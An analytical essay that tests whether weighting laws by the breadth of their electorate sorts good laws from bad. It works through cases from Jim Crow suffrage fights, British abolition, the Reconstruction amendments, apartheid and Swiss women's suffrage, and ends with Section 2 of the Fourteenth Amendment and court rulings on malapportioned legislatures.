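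Many white men who voted no in 1905 were protecting their own right to vote. The grandfather clause covered men who could vote in 1869 and their male descendants, so it left out many immigrants and their sons. A thesis on the campaign, *The Poe Amendment's Defeat*, adds that voters distrusted the Democratic organisation behind the proposal and had little fear of Black political control. Immigrants, Black voters and political reformers formed the opposing coalition, according to Salisbury University's *Black Voters on Delmarva*. The amendment lost by more than 34,000 votes, so WETA is wrong to say that it barely failed.

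The 1909 amendment exempted naturalised citizens and their male descendants, and the no vote fell by more than five percentage points, as one would expect if self-protection had mattered in 1905. But self-protection does not explain the 1911 result, when the amendment would have let every white man vote and still lost by the widest margin. Turnout had fallen by a third, and the proposal openly breached the Fifteenth Amendment. Democrats had also passed a bill limiting voter registration in 1911 to white men. The governor vetoed it after objections even from white supremacists further south, who feared it would endanger their own less explicit rules.

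County returns also suggest that white opinion varied with local conditions. Gray and Jenkins used 72 results from 23 counties and Baltimore over the three referendums, and found that support for the amendments peaked where about a quarter of the population was Black. Support was lower in nearly all-white counties. It was also lower in the counties with the largest Black share of the population, presumably because more of the voters there were Black.

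None of this amounted to a rejection of segregation. Two years after the first referendum, voters elected a House with 71 Democrats and 30 Republicans, the same numbers as in 1903, and in 1908 the new legislature extended segregation to electric railways. Baltimore voted almost two to one against disenfranchisement in the first referendum and again in 1911. Between those votes, in 1910, its city government passed an ordinance separating residential blocks by race. White Marylanders who wanted Black men to keep the vote, or at least did not want to risk their own, could also support segregation.

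Maryland did, however, make voting harder for men who could not read. In 1901 the state removed party emblems from its ballots and stopped grouping candidates by party. Turnout in presidential elections was above 80 per cent of eligible men throughout the 1880s and 1890s, and afterwards fell to between the mid-60s and low 70s. A second ballot law, passed in 1904, removed party names from ballots in eleven counties. Gray and Jenkins estimate that it cut turnout by about thirteen percentage points in the counties with the largest Black populations. It came too late to affect the legislature that passed the coach law.

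Even at the lower level of turnout, about a third of all Maryland adults voted for president. A segregation law with an effective breadth of 0.33 would score higher than Louisiana's civil rights act of 1869, which scores 0.28.

Oklahoma's voters were less consistent. In 1910 they approved a literacy test with a grandfather clause by 135,443 votes to 106,222. After the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that clause in 1915, Democrats proposed a version that exempted veterans and their descendants, and voters rejected it by 133,140 to 90,605. Socialists joined Republicans in opposing it, according to Gray and Jenkins. The separate-coach law stayed in force throughout.

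### What changed when Black voters left and returned

Economists have measured the effect of the Black vote on public spending more precisely than anyone has measured its effect on segregation statutes. Naidu (2012), in *Suffrage, Schooling, and Sorting in the Post-Bellum U.S. South*, compared neighbouring counties on opposite sides of state borders. Such counties tend to have similar soil, crops and labour markets, so if only one state adopts a poll tax, a gap that then opens between the neighbours is more likely to come from the new law than a gap between whole states would be.

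Poll taxes and literacy tests each lowered turnout by 8 to 22 per cent and raised the Democratic share of the vote by 1 to 7 per cent. Disenfranchisement also cut the number of teachers per child in Black schools by 10 to 23 per cent, but had no significant effect on white schools. A cut of that size would take a Black school from 50 children per teacher to between 56 and 65.

The contrast with white schools is important because a bad harvest or a general fall in tax revenue should have hurt Black and white schools alike. But a state that restricted the vote may have changed its school-funding rules at about the same time, and a comparison across the border would include the effect of both changes. On the other hand, violence and fraud had kept many Black men from voting before these laws passed, so the estimates probably understate the effect of removing Black voters altogether.

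Cascio and Washington's *Valuing the Vote* (2012) studied the reverse change. The Voting Rights Act of 1965 ended literacy tests in seven of the eleven Southern states. Before the Act, fewer than 8 per cent of Black adults in Mississippi were registered to vote. By 1967, more than half of Black adults were registered in every Southern state, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's 2012 summary of the research.

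The published version of *Valuing the Vote* combines three comparisons over a 20-year period: before and after the Act, between counties with larger and smaller Black populations, and between states that had used literacy tests and states that had not. The last comparison accounts for changes that affected heavily Black counties across the South, such as new federal anti-poverty programmes. Turnout and state money both rose more in the heavily Black counties of the states that had lost their literacy tests.

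State transfers per person rose by 0.57 per cent for each additional percentage point of Black population, according to Salon's *How the prison industrial complex is corrupting American elections* (2015). A county that was 29 per cent Black would therefore have received about 16 per cent more per person than a county with no Black residents. Cascio and Washington also estimate that transfers rose roughly in proportion to turnout, so a county where turnout grew by 10 per cent received about 10 per cent more from the state.

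State money probably tracked turnout because politicians began to compete for people who could now vote. The federal government also began supervising these states' elections in 1965, and officials' fear of further intervention may explain some of the effect, but it is hard to see why that fear would make the money track turnout so closely.

### Defeating a law and bargaining over it

A group of voters can use its votes to defeat a law, or to bargain over how legislators word it, how officials enforce it and how much money the group's schools receive. Defeating a law takes a majority, but a minority of 20 per cent can often bargain, because it needs only enough votes to affect some politicians' chances of re-election.

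The evidence for bargaining over money is strong, because spending moved in the expected direction both when Black voters lost the vote and when they regained it. There is much less evidence for bargaining over wording and enforcement. Tennessee's Black legislators won a higher penalty for railways that mistreated first-class passengers, but the railways largely ignored the law.

Evidence that Black voters could defeat segregation laws is weaker outside the states where they were a majority. Tennessee's 1881 repeal bill came within two votes of passing, while Arkansas's coach law passed easily ten years later. Black voters defeated a voting law, not a segregation law, in Maryland in 1909, and they had help from white men who accepted segregation. Johnson expected Southern segregation laws to change if Black Southerners ever gained full use of the vote. That prediction is hard to test on the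 1960s because Congress and the federal courts were dismantling segregation at the same time.

The weighting's assumption holds best in South Carolina and Mississippi, and is plausible in Louisiana and Georgia, where Black voters needed few or no white allies. In Arkansas, Tennessee and Texas, a full electorate would probably still have passed a railway segregation law, perhaps with better cars for Black passengers and more teachers in Black schools. Most of that difference would have appeared in state budgets and in what railways provided, because the statute could have required "equal but separate" coaches in the same words.

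## What does the weighting do to other historical legislation?

Outside segregation, the weighting introduces more errors than it corrects. It discounts the laws that ended slavery and those that gave women the vote. Of the fourteen enactments tested here, it gives the most weight to the 1942 statute that enforced the removal of Japanese Americans from the West Coast. It does work well for South Africa's apartheid laws.

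### Whose judgment counts

Deciding whether the rule wrongly discounts a law requires judging whether the law was good. The standard here is how the country that passed the law later treated it. A law counts as approved if later generations kept it or built on it and no major party wants to reverse it. It counts as condemned if the country later rejected it on principle. Repeal alone doesn't count as condemnation, since Parliament repealed Britain's Slavery Abolition Act in 1998 only because it was obsolete.

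Nine of the fourteen laws count as approved and five as condemned. Congress ended Chinese exclusion in 1943, abolished the 1920s immigration quotas in 1965, apologised to Japanese Americans in 1988 for interning them, and repealed the Defense of Marriage Act in 2022. South Africa dismantled apartheid in the early 1990s. The condemnation of the Defense of Marriage Act is the least settled of the five, because many Americans still oppose same-sex marriage.

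Later electorates were mostly broader, so this standard should favour the weighting slightly. However, the fourteen laws include cases chosen for their difficulty, so the number of errors is not an estimate of how often the rule would fail across all legislation.

### Fourteen scores

The scores below use effective breadth, the reading that worked best on Jim Crow laws. They count women among the governed adults. For American laws, they use the election that chose the House of Representatives, because voters replace only a third of the Senate at a time.

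The modern American figures are the most reliable. The U.S. Census Bureau's *Statistical Abstract of the United States* (2012) lists the share of the voting-age population that voted in House elections as 42.1 per cent in 1934, 45.4 per cent in 1962 and 36.5 per cent in 1994. That population includes non-citizens, as the formula requires. The *Abstract*'s table has no House figure for 1940, but Brookings' *Turnout in Presidential and House Elections, 1930* (2024) gives 55.4 per cent.

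Earlier turnout figures need converting into shares of all adults. Infoplease's *Voter Participation in Presidential Elections, 1824–1928* gives 73.8 per cent for 1864, apparently as a share of eligible voters. The states that stayed in the Union had about 71 per cent of the country's population, and about half of their adults were men. Subtracting Black men and immigrants who could not vote leaves roughly a third of American adults eligible, so effective breadth was about 0.25. The same method gives 0.37 for 1880.

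Turnout in 1918 and 1922 can be estimated by lowering the figures for the preceding presidential elections, since fewer people vote in midterms. About 31 per cent of all adults voted in 1916 and 44 per cent in 1920. Turnout fell by a fifth between 1932 and 1934 and by a third between 1992 and 1994. A drop of about a quarter would give 0.23 for 1918 and 0.32 for 1922.

| Law | Election behind it | Effective breadth | Outcome at a cut-off of 0.3 |
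|---|---|---|---|
| Slave Trade Act, 1807 | 1806 | about 0.02 | Wrongly discounted |
| Slavery Abolition Act, 1833 | 1832 | 0.05 | Wrongly discounted |
| Thirteenth Amendment, 1865 | 1862–63 | about 0.25 | Wrongly discounted |
| Fourteenth Amendment, 1868 | 1864–65 | about 0.25 | Wrongly discounted |
| Fifteenth Amendment, 1870 | 1866–68 | 0.25 to 0.32 | Too close to call |
| Chinese Exclusion Act, 1882 | 1880 | 0.37 | Wrongly kept |
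| Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 1918 | about 0.23 | Wrongly discounted |
| Immigration Act, 1924 | 1922 | about 0.32 | Wrongly kept, narrowly |
| Social Security Act, 1935 | 1934 | 0.42 | Rightly kept |
| Public Law 503 (Japanese American removal), 1942 | 1940 | 0.55 | Wrongly kept |
| South Africa's apartheid acts, 1950 | 1948 | 0.17 | Rightly discounted |
| Civil Rights Act, 1964 | 1962 | 0.45 | Rightly kept |
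| Swiss women's suffrage, 1971 | 1971 referendum | about 0.22 | Wrongly discounted |
| Defense of Marriage Act, 1996 | 1994 | 0.37 | Wrongly kept |

At a cut-off of 0.3, the rule classifies three of the fourteen laws correctly, or four if it classifies the Fifteenth Amendment correctly. A cut-off of 0.2 gets eight right and a cut-off of 0.4 gets six. Giving every law full weight would get nine right, because nine of the laws are approved ones, and no cut-off does better. Any cut-off high enough to discount the apartheid acts also discounts both British acts against slavery.

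A sliding scale does no better, because the five condemned laws have a higher average weight (0.36) than the nine approved laws (0.24).

Formal breadth produces a different set of errors. It depends mostly on whether women could vote, so the American laws passed before 1920 score between about 0.3 and 0.55 and the later ones around 0.9. The Immigration Act of 1924 would carry more than twice the weight of the amendment that abolished slavery.

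### Narrow electorates that abolished slavery

Historians estimate that the electorate of England and Wales grew from about 200,000 in 1689 to 366,000 on the eve of the 1832 Reform Act, according to *An introduction to how many people could, and did, vote* from ECPPEC, a research project on eighteenth-century elections. England and Wales had about 4.8 million adults in 1806, so formal breadth before the Act was at most 0.08.

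The effective breadth of the electorate was much lower because most seats were uncontested. The University of Warwick lists between 75,000 and 106,000 people voting in England and Wales at each general election from 1826 to 1831. If the election of 1806 was similar, about one adult in fifty voted for the Parliament that banned the slave trade.

The Reform Act raised the English and Welsh electorate to around 650,000, or about 18 per cent of adult men, according to The Open University's *Parliamentary reform*. The share for the whole United Kingdom was probably lower. Spychal (2026), in *How many people could vote in the UK*, found that at most 20.8 per cent of men in England were registered in 1847, but only 7.5 per cent in Ireland. Those figures are too high, because a man with property in several constituencies could register in each. The Slavery Abolition Act of 1833 scores 0.05, based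 on the 390,700 people who voted in 1832. Including the enslaved adults in the colonies, whom the act affected most, would lower its score by less than 0.01.

The slave trade's defenders benefited from the narrow franchise. Robert Sewell, a former attorney-general of Jamaica, won a seat at Grampound in 1796 and spoke in Parliament against abolition. Grampound had about 69 voters in 1818.

People without a vote could still put pressure on Parliament. In three months of 1788 it received more than 100 petitions against the slave trade, according to ECPPEC's *Slavery, Abolition & Black Voters*, and campaigners organised boycotts of sugar grown by enslaved people. At the general election of 1807, just after the Slave Trade Act passed, Henry Lascelles stood in Yorkshire. His family owned 1,277 enslaved people, yet his committee promised that he would oppose any attempt to repeal the act. None of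 this proves that most Britons opposed the trade. Slavery was absent from many campaigns, and in 1830 Edward Protheroe, who supported abolition, lost in the slave-trading port of Bristol. Still, the evidence suggests much more public support for the act than a score of 0.02 implies.

The terms of the 1833 act give the weighting some support. Parliament, where slave owners had many allies, paid the owners £20 million in compensation. It paid the people they had enslaved nothing and forced most of them to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices" for several more years. Some discount for those terms seems reasonable, but the formula can only discount the act as a whole, including the abolition of slavery.

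### The Reconstruction amendments

The Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery, the Fourteenth guaranteed citizenship and equal protection, and the Fifteenth barred racial restrictions on voting. The Congresses that approved the first two had few or no members from the Confederate states. When Congress approved the Fifteenth in February 1869, most of those states had members again, but Virginia, Mississippi and Texas did not.

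State legislatures also had to ratify each amendment, and their electorates varied. In 1865, legislatures elected only by white men in eight former Confederate states helped ratify the Thirteenth Amendment. Some of them also passed Black Codes. Congress required most Southern states to ratify the Fourteenth Amendment to regain their seats, and later required the last few to ratify the Fifteenth as well. By then Black men were voting in the South, but many former Confederates could not. The formula assumes that one electorate chooses one legislature, so it has no obvious way to combine these different electorates into a single score.

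A low weight for the Thirteenth Amendment may accurately reflect opinion in 1865. Lincoln, whose party had endorsed the amendment, won 55 per cent of the vote in 1864. Suppose that 55 per cent of white men in the Union states supported abolition, that all Black men did, and that all white men in the Confederate states opposed it. In a vote of all men in the country, the amendment would then have had about 52 per cent support. The Congress chosen by the actual electorate passed it with the required two-thirds majorities, partly because the amendment's strongest opponents had seceded.

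An analyst asking what Americans believed in 1865 would therefore be right to distrust those majorities. But the weighting is meant to help find values worth following, so giving a law too much or too little weight matters. Discounting the Thirteenth Amendment removes strong evidence against slavery, while many Southern slave codes would keep almost as much weight as the amendment because their electorates were almost as broad. Even in a state where half the adults were enslaved, white men were about a quarter of all adults.

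### Broad electorates that passed condemned laws

The Chinese Exclusion Act barred Chinese labourers from entering the country for ten years, and Congress later extended it. Turnout in 1880 was 79.4 per cent of eligible voters, higher than in any presidential election in the first three decades of the twentieth century. Chinese immigrants could not vote because they could not become citizens, but they numbered only about 105,000 in a country of 50 million. Letting them all vote would have raised the act's score by about 0.004 at most.

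Public Law 503 made it a crime to disobey the military orders that removed about 120,000 Japanese Americans from their homes. Both houses passed it by voice vote. Most of the adults affected were immigrants whom the law barred from citizenship, and many of their American-born children were too young to vote. As with the Chinese in 1882, the group was too small for its exclusion to affect the law's score.

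The Immigration Act of 1924 set quotas by national origin and barred most immigration from Asia. Most of the people it kept out lived abroad, so the formula leaves them out of $A$. If $A$ also counted everyone a law forbids to enter, on the grounds that the law governs them too, it would include most of the world's adults, and every immigration law would score near zero, whether generous or harsh.

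The Defense of Marriage Act limited marriage under federal law to one man and one woman and let states refuse to recognise same-sex marriages from elsewhere. Gay and lesbian citizens could vote in the 1994 midterms, but most other voters disagreed with them. The Act's score of 0.37 reflects low turnout in that election, and a rule based on who was allowed to vote would not have discounted it.

Turnout also distorts the comparison between these laws and their reversals. The scores in the last column use the election that chose the House in each case.

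| Condemned law | Effective breadth | Later reversal | Effective breadth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese Exclusion Act, 1882 | 0.37 | Repeal, 1943 | 0.33 |
| Immigration Act, 1924 | 0.32 | End of national-origins quotas, 1965 | 0.58 |
| Public Law 503, 1942 | 0.55 | Apology and compensation, 1988 | 0.34 |
| Defense of Marriage Act, 1996 | 0.37 | Repeal, 2022 | about 0.6 |

The last score is based on a figure lower than Brookings' 64.9 per cent for 2020, because Brookings' recent figures are up to a tenth higher than the Census Bureau's for the same elections.

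In two of the four cases, the condemned law outweighs its reversal. The removal of Japanese Americans has a weight of 0.55, and the apology has 0.34. Much of the gap arises because voters elected the first Congress in a presidential year and the second in a midterm. Election timing also affects the Defense of Marriage Act, which would have scored 0.51 if Congress had passed it in 1993 instead of 1996. Neither difference reflects how fairly the electorate represented the population.

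### Apartheid

Outside the United States, the weighting works best on South Africa's 1950 laws. White people, who made up about a fifth of the population, cast almost all of the 1,073,364 ballots in the 1948 election. The 1951 census counted 12,671,000 residents, according to MDWiki's *1960 South African census*. If half were adults, effective breadth was 0.17.

The Population Registration Act classified every resident as White, Black or Coloured, based on appearance, descent and social acceptance, according to South African History Online. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Key Apartheid Legislation in South Africa* notes that a board settled disputed cases. The Group Areas Act assigned each group places to live and work, which led to the eviction of thousands of people. Other acts that year banned extramarital sex between white and Black people and let a minister restrict anyone he considered a communist,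 under a definition broad enough to cover most opponents of the government.

The rule succeeds here because the excluded group was about four-fifths of the population. In the American South, excluding a quarter or a third of adults changed the score much less.

South Africa also shows how women's suffrage can raise the score of a racially exclusive electorate. White women joined the voters' roll in 1930, according to South African History Online's *The 1910 election*. The roll grew from 413,136 names in 1924 to 1,337,534 in 1948. Population growth accounts for part of the increase, but adding white women roughly doubled the apartheid acts' scores, though Black South Africans gained nothing from the change.

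Even 0.17 overstates the support for apartheid. The two parties that formed the government after the 1948 election won about 444,000 votes, fewer than the outgoing United Party's 524,000. They won more seats because rural constituencies, where they were strong, could have fewer voters than urban ones. By one calculation, equal constituencies would have given the United Party a majority by itself. The winning parties' voters made up about 7 per cent of South African adults.

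The rule also discounts the repeal of apartheid laws. South African History Online dates the repeal of the Separate Amenities Act to 1990 and of the Population Registration Act to 1991. Black South Africans could not vote for Parliament until 1994, so a parliament chosen by a narrow electorate passed both repeals.

### Social Security and civil rights

The Social Security Act and the Civil Rights Act score well, at 0.42 and 0.45, but these are national averages. Many of the Southern members of Congress who voted on the two acts represented places where most Black adults still could not vote.

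The Social Security Act created old-age pensions and supported unemployment insurance, but it left out farm and domestic workers. Most Black workers in the South had such jobs. Some historians blame Southern members of Congress, who wanted to keep cheap labour dependent on local employers. Others think officials doubted that they could collect payroll taxes from farms and households. If the first explanation is right, a restricted electorate shaped the exclusion, which people now criticise, yet the formula gives it the same weight, 0.42, as the pensions. Congress extended coverage to many of these workers in the 1950s.

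The restricted electorates mainly elected opponents of the Civil Rights Act. The House first passed the bill in February 1964 by 290 votes to 130. Members from the former Confederate states voted against it by 97 to 7. If each of their votes counted for half, because fewer of their constituents could vote, support would rise from 69 to 78 per cent.

$$\frac{283 + 3.5}{(283 + 3.5) + (33 + 48.5)} \approx 0.78$$

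Weighting each member's vote by the breadth of the electorate in that member's district is more informative than giving the whole Congress one score. It would treat Southern opposition to the Civil Rights Act as less representative than Northern support for it. But it needs a recorded vote, and Congress passed Public Law 503 without one. It also wouldn't mark down the Defense of Marriage Act, which passed with large majorities from every part of the country.

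### Laws that widen the vote

Every extension of the franchise comes from people who already had power. Suppose $E_0$ people can vote before a reform and $E_1$ can vote after it. The reform has a weight of $E_0/A$, and the next legislature's laws have a weight of $E_1/A$. Since $E_1$ is larger, the formula gives the law that widened the vote less weight than the ordinary laws that follow it.

Britain's Reform Act of 1832 is an extreme example. In 1831, 74,638 people voted in England and Wales, about one adult in a hundred. Laws passed by the next Parliament, which was elected under the act, score about five times as high as the act itself.

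Swiss men rejected women's suffrage in a 1959 referendum, with 66.9 per cent against, and approved it in a 1971 referendum, with 65.7 per cent in favour (Library of Congress, 2021). Women outnumbered men among Swiss adults, and a critic quoted by the Swiss National Library complained that the vote would ignore their views. Since only men could vote either time, formal breadth is nearly the same for the refusal and the reform. Effective breadth is higher for the refusal, at about 0.27 compared with 0.22 for the reform, because about 979,000 men voted in 1959 and 945,000 in 1971, while the population grew by nearly a fifth.

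Some cantons, the Swiss states, gave women the vote earlier. The Swiss Parliament lists eight that rejected women's suffrage between 1946 and 1951, including Vaud, Geneva and Neuchâtel. Those three voted yes in the 1959 federal referendum and then let women vote in cantonal elections. The last canton, Appenzell Innerrhoden, did so only after a federal court ruling in 1990. The formula cannot score that change because no electorate enacted it.

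Teele (2020), in *Women & the Vote*, groups countries by how they enfranchised women. In about 44 per cent, women gained the vote gradually, after at least some men. A colonial ruler or occupying power imposed women's suffrage in 28 per cent. Another 15 per cent gave the vote to all men and women together when they first introduced it, and 14 per cent followed a mixed route, often when democracy returned after a dictatorship.

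The formula handles each of the main routes to wider suffrage badly. It gives a gradual reform the weight of the smaller electorate that existed before it. An imposed reform may score zero, since the people it governed could not vote for the government that imposed it. A country that introduces universal suffrage all at once may have no earlier electorate to measure.

The problem is smaller when reform proceeds gradually, state by state. McConnaughy (2013) points out in *Bringing Politics Back In* that most voting rights now in the U.S. Constitution followed changes that states had already made. Women in several states helped elect the Congress that approved the Nineteenth Amendment, so the amendment's formal breadth was about 0.55, slightly above the maximum for an all-male electorate. It still scores far below the laws passed after 1920.

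Laws that take the vote away, by contrast, gain from the weighting, because the electorate behind them still includes the people they exclude. New Jersey let some women vote in its early years and later limited the vote to men. The formula gives the law that excluded women the weight of an electorate that included some of them, while the law that eventually restored their vote gets the weight of an electorate without them. Scoring a suffrage law by the smaller of the electorates before and after it, as suggested for Mississippi's constitution, removes the exclusion's advantage but does not raise the weight of the restoration.

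The reasons legislators widen the vote raise a deeper problem for the weighting. *Workers of the World, Unite!* (Aidt and Jensen, 2014) found that European countries tended to extend the vote between 1820 and 1938 when revolutions nearby made the threat of one at home seem greater. *Conquered or Granted?* (2009), a worldwide statistical history, likewise concludes that poorer classes fought their way into representative institutions. Teele emphasises party competition in explaining women's suffrage. Politicians who expected women's support had a reason to enfranchise them before the next election, and suffrage movements gave those politicians information about how women might vote.

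In each account, legislators were responding to people who could not yet vote, so counting only the electorate understates how many people the law represents. This matters most for suffrage laws, but Britain's petitions against the slave trade suggest it can also matter for other laws.

### Comparing each law with its own period

One repair is to stop measuring old laws against universal suffrage, which almost no country had before the twentieth century. The rule would instead divide a law's breadth, $b$, by the average breadth of other electorates at the time:

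$$\text{relative weight} = \frac{b_{\text{law}}}{\bar{b}_{\text{period}}}$$

The obvious source for the average is V-Dem, a research project at the University of Gothenburg that scores countries' political institutions. Our World in Data's *Share of population with suffrage* (2026) presents V-Dem's estimates of the share of adult citizens with a legal right to vote, from 1789 to 2025. A country where all men but no women may vote scores 50 per cent, and one with no provision for elections scores zero. These estimates measure the formal breadth of the electorate, so the law's own score must measure formal breadth too.

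Suppose the rule discounts a law when its electorate is less than half as broad as the average. Britain's acts of 1807 and 1833 would probably avoid the discount, because so many countries held no national elections. The Reconstruction amendments would avoid it easily. The Nineteenth Amendment probably would too, since most countries had not yet enfranchised women in 1918.

The apartheid acts would get less weight than before, as they should, because many more countries let all adults vote by 1950. But the Swiss reform of 1971 would also get less weight. By then women could vote in almost all of Europe, according to the Swiss Federal Archives, and only about 38 per cent of adults living in Switzerland could vote.

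None of the four condemned American laws would receive less weight. The United States had one of the world's broader electorates in 1882, so the Chinese Exclusion Act would score even higher than it did when measured against universal suffrage.

The results depend on which electorates supply the comparison. The table uses the same threshold of one half and rough estimates of formal breadth.

| Comparison group | Laws judged correctly, of 14 | Main errors |
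|---|---|---|
| Other laws of the same country and period | 9 | Keeps everything, including apartheid |
| Average of all countries at the time | probably 9 | Discounts the Swiss reform; keeps the four condemned American laws |
| Broadest electorates of the time | about 7 | Also discounts Britain's acts against slavery |

Comparing a law with others from the same country gives nearly every law a weight close to 1, which is effectively no weighting. Comparing it with the broadest electorates fails the act of 1833, because white men in the United States had much wider voting rights than British men. Comparing it with the average of all countries works better and removes up to six of the plain formula's errors, but it gets no more laws right than giving every law full weight. It correctly discounts apartheid but also wrongly discounts the Swiss reform.

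The repair also adds errors among the segregation laws, because it judges each electorate by the standards of its time. The plain formula discounts the Black Codes because their electorate, at most about a quarter of Louisiana's adults, was narrow compared with universal suffrage. But it was broad for 1865, when registered voters in Britain were only about 8 per cent of adults, so the repair would restore the Black Codes to full weight.

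Comparing Southern states with other American states would give the later Jim Crow laws less weight, because nearly half of all adults in many Northern states could vote. It would not reduce the weight of the railway laws of 1887 to 1891, when about the same share of adults could vote in Southern states as in Northern ones. Choosing a different comparison group for each country or period would fit the known cases better, but researchers could then choose the group that gave the answer they wanted.

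There is a reasonable case for some adjustment for a law's period. A country that excludes people whom most others let vote has usually done so deliberately, as South Africa had by 1950. Comparing laws with others of their time identifies such countries without dismissing everything before women's suffrage. But the adjustment has a basic flaw as a measure of evidence, since the lack of parliamentary elections in other countries did not make the British Parliament of 1807 any more representative of British women or labourers.

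The V-Dem figures would add another problem because, for independent countries, they count only citizens, not everyone the law governs. According to South African History Online, the government planned to assign Black South Africans to "homelands" and take away their South African citizenship. Read literally, a measure based on citizens would show the franchise broadening as more Black people lost their citizenship, even though no one had gained the vote.

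## Has any constitution or court cut the powers of a legislature whose electorate was restricted?

Since 1868 the U.S. Constitution has included a penalty for states that restrict the vote, but Congress has never applied it. The penalty would take seats in Congress away from a state but leave the state's own laws in full force. Courts have also let stand almost all laws passed by legislatures elected from unlawful districts. In 2022 North Carolina's highest court limited such a legislature's power to propose constitutional amendments, but no court has struck down an amendment under that ruling.

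### Fewer seats for states that bar voters

Before the Civil War, a state's seats in the House of Representatives depended on its free population plus three-fifths of the people enslaved there. After abolition, freed people would count in full, so the defeated Southern states stood to gain seats even if they let no Black man vote. Congress wrote Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment to make them choose between letting Black men vote and losing seats.

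Under Section 2, a state counts as having fewer people if it denies the vote to some of its adult male citizens or limits their right to vote "in any way". There is an exception for men who lost the vote for rebellion or another crime. If $P$ is the state's population, $M$ is the number of adult male citizens and $D$ is the number whose vote the state denies or limits, then

$$\text{population counted} = P \times \left(1 - \frac{D}{M}\right)$$

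Suppose a state of 1,000,000 people has 200,000 adult male citizens and bars 100,000 of them from voting. It then counts as a state of 500,000. If each House seat represents 100,000 people, its delegation falls from ten to five. Its electoral votes fall from twelve to seven, because a state has one elector for each member it has in the House and Senate.

Section 2 of the Fourteenth Amendment is close to franchise-breadth weighting, except that it compares the electorate with adult male citizens instead of all adults, so in 1868 a state could bar all women from voting without losing any representation.

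Section 2 also differs from the proposal in what it weights. It reduces a state's representation in Congress but leaves the state's own laws in full force, so a law segregating its trains would bind passengers exactly as before. The penalty would affect votes on federal laws. On the Civil Rights Act, for example, halving the number of Southern members of Congress would have had much the same effect as counting each Southern vote as a half.

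Mississippi could have lost up to five of its seven House seats under the penalty. In 1892, 79,000 of the state's 269,000 men of voting age were registered. If all the others had counted as barred, its 1.3 million people would have counted as about 380,000, enough for two seats at the time's ratio of about 174,000 people per seat. The loss might have been smaller, since some unregistered men had criminal convictions or had not tried to register. Without the penalty, Black residents still counted towards all seven seats, and an almost entirely white electorate filled them.

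### Why Congress never applied the penalty

Wilkins (2024), writing for the federal appeals court in Washington in *Citizens for Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau*, calls Section 2 "historically neglected". Part of the difficulty was measuring $D$. In 1870 census takers tried to record every adult male citizen whose right to vote his state had denied or limited. They found only about 40,000 nationwide, or about 0.5% of adult male citizens. Officials distrusted the figure because it depended on each census taker's understanding of election law, and Congress distributed the seats in 1872 without a reduction. A count of legal barriers would also have missed men whom violence kept from the polls.

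Edgar Crumpacker, a Republican congressman from Indiana, revived the idea after the 1900 census. By then several Southern states had written their exclusions into law, and their voter rolls showed the effect. Crumpacker proposed cutting those states' delegations when Congress redistributed the House seats, but the House refused in 1901. The Republican platform of 1904 endorsed a reduction, and Republicans controlled both houses of Congress and the presidency for years afterwards, yet none of Crumpacker's later proposals became law. The main obstacle by that time was probably a lack of political will, since figures were easier to obtain.

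Taking away a state's seats was also open to a reasonable objection on principle. The Fifteenth Amendment, ratified two years after the Fourteenth, prohibited the racial exclusions that Section 2 only penalised, so enforcing the penalty could look like accepting the exclusions as long as the state gave up seats.

Private citizens have had no more success in court. In 1945 a federal appeals court refused to decide whether Virginia's poll tax should cost the state seats, treating this as a matter for the political branches. In 1966 another upheld the dismissal of a similar suit. In the latest attempt, the non-profit Citizens for Constitutional Integrity sued the Census Bureau in 2021. It argued that the Bureau should have reduced each state's population to account for people whom registration and photo identification laws kept from voting.

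The group had members in New York, Pennsylvania and Virginia, and had to show that those states would have gained seats. That is hard to show because the House has a fixed total of 435 seats, so a state can gain one only if another state loses one. If every state barred the same share of its citizens, no seats would move. The group's own analyst got inconsistent results. Adjusting every state for the share of citizens who could vote gave Virginia an extra seat and took one from New York, but adjusting only Wisconsin, for its photo identification law, moved a seat from Wisconsin to New York.

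A panel of three federal judges dismissed the case in 2023, partly because the analyst had not estimated how many people each state's identification laws disenfranchised. Wilkins and two colleagues upheld the dismissal on 10 September 2024. Neither court decided whether the Bureau had violated Section 2. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Citizens For Constitutional Integrity v. Census Bureau* lists no activity since then.

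### Laws from legislatures with unequal districts

Courts first dealt with unfairly elected legislatures on a large scale in the 1960s, when the usual problem was that districts had unequal populations. Alabama had not redrawn its legislative districts since 1901, the year of the convention that disenfranchised most of its Black voters. By 1960, Jefferson County, which includes Birmingham, had more than 600,000 people and elected one state senator. Lowndes County also elected one senator, with about 15,000 people. Most of them were Black, and almost none of the Black residents were registered to vote.

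In Reynolds v. Sims (1964), the U.S. Supreme Court held that both houses of a state legislature must have districts of roughly equal population. Chief Justice Earl Warren reasoned that a person whose vote counts for less is "that much less a citizen". Franchise-breadth weighting would not reflect this inequality, because a voter in Lowndes County and a voter in Jefferson County each add one to $E$.

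The ruling raised the question of whether laws that such legislatures had already passed were still valid, including decades of criminal law, taxes and budgets in many states. Warren gave no sign that any of them were void, and even allowed judges to let an election go ahead under unlawful districts if there was too little time to change them. Two years earlier, in Baker v. Carr, Justice William Douglas had agreed with an Iowa court that a legislature elected under an unfair scheme is still "a legislature empowered to act".

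The opinions in the Supreme Court of North Carolina's *N.C. State Conference of The Nat'l Ass'n v. Moore* (2022) review how other courts handled the question. In 1930, Illinois voters asked a court to remove the whole legislature because it had failed to redraw its districts after each census since 1911. The judges pointed out that only a legislature could redraw them, so if the existing one had no lawful authority, no lawful legislature could ever exist again and every law since 1911 would be invalid. A North Carolina merchant made a similar argument against a tax law in 1939, and the state's highest court called it "Quite a devastating argument, if sound" but declined to rule on it.

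In Dawson v. Bomar (1963), a Tennessee prisoner asked a federal appeals court to strike down only the state's death penalty statute, on the ground that the legislature had unequal districts. The court refused to single out one statute because judges would then be choosing among laws by their own view of their "wisdom, morality, or appropriateness". The same objection applies to anyone who discounts segregation laws for their narrow electorate but keeps public health laws from the same legislature.

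Courts usually justify these results with the de facto officer doctrine, under which the acts of someone who appears to hold an office lawfully remain valid even if that person had no right to it. A typical case is an elected judge who later turns out to have been too old for the post. The people the judge sentenced or divorced had no practical way to check the judge's eligibility. Without the doctrine, every marriage, contract and conviction would depend on whether some official had a right to office, and striking down all the acts of a legislature would leave the state without much of its law. The doctrine does not protect usurpers, who take power without any plausible claim to it, and all their acts are void.

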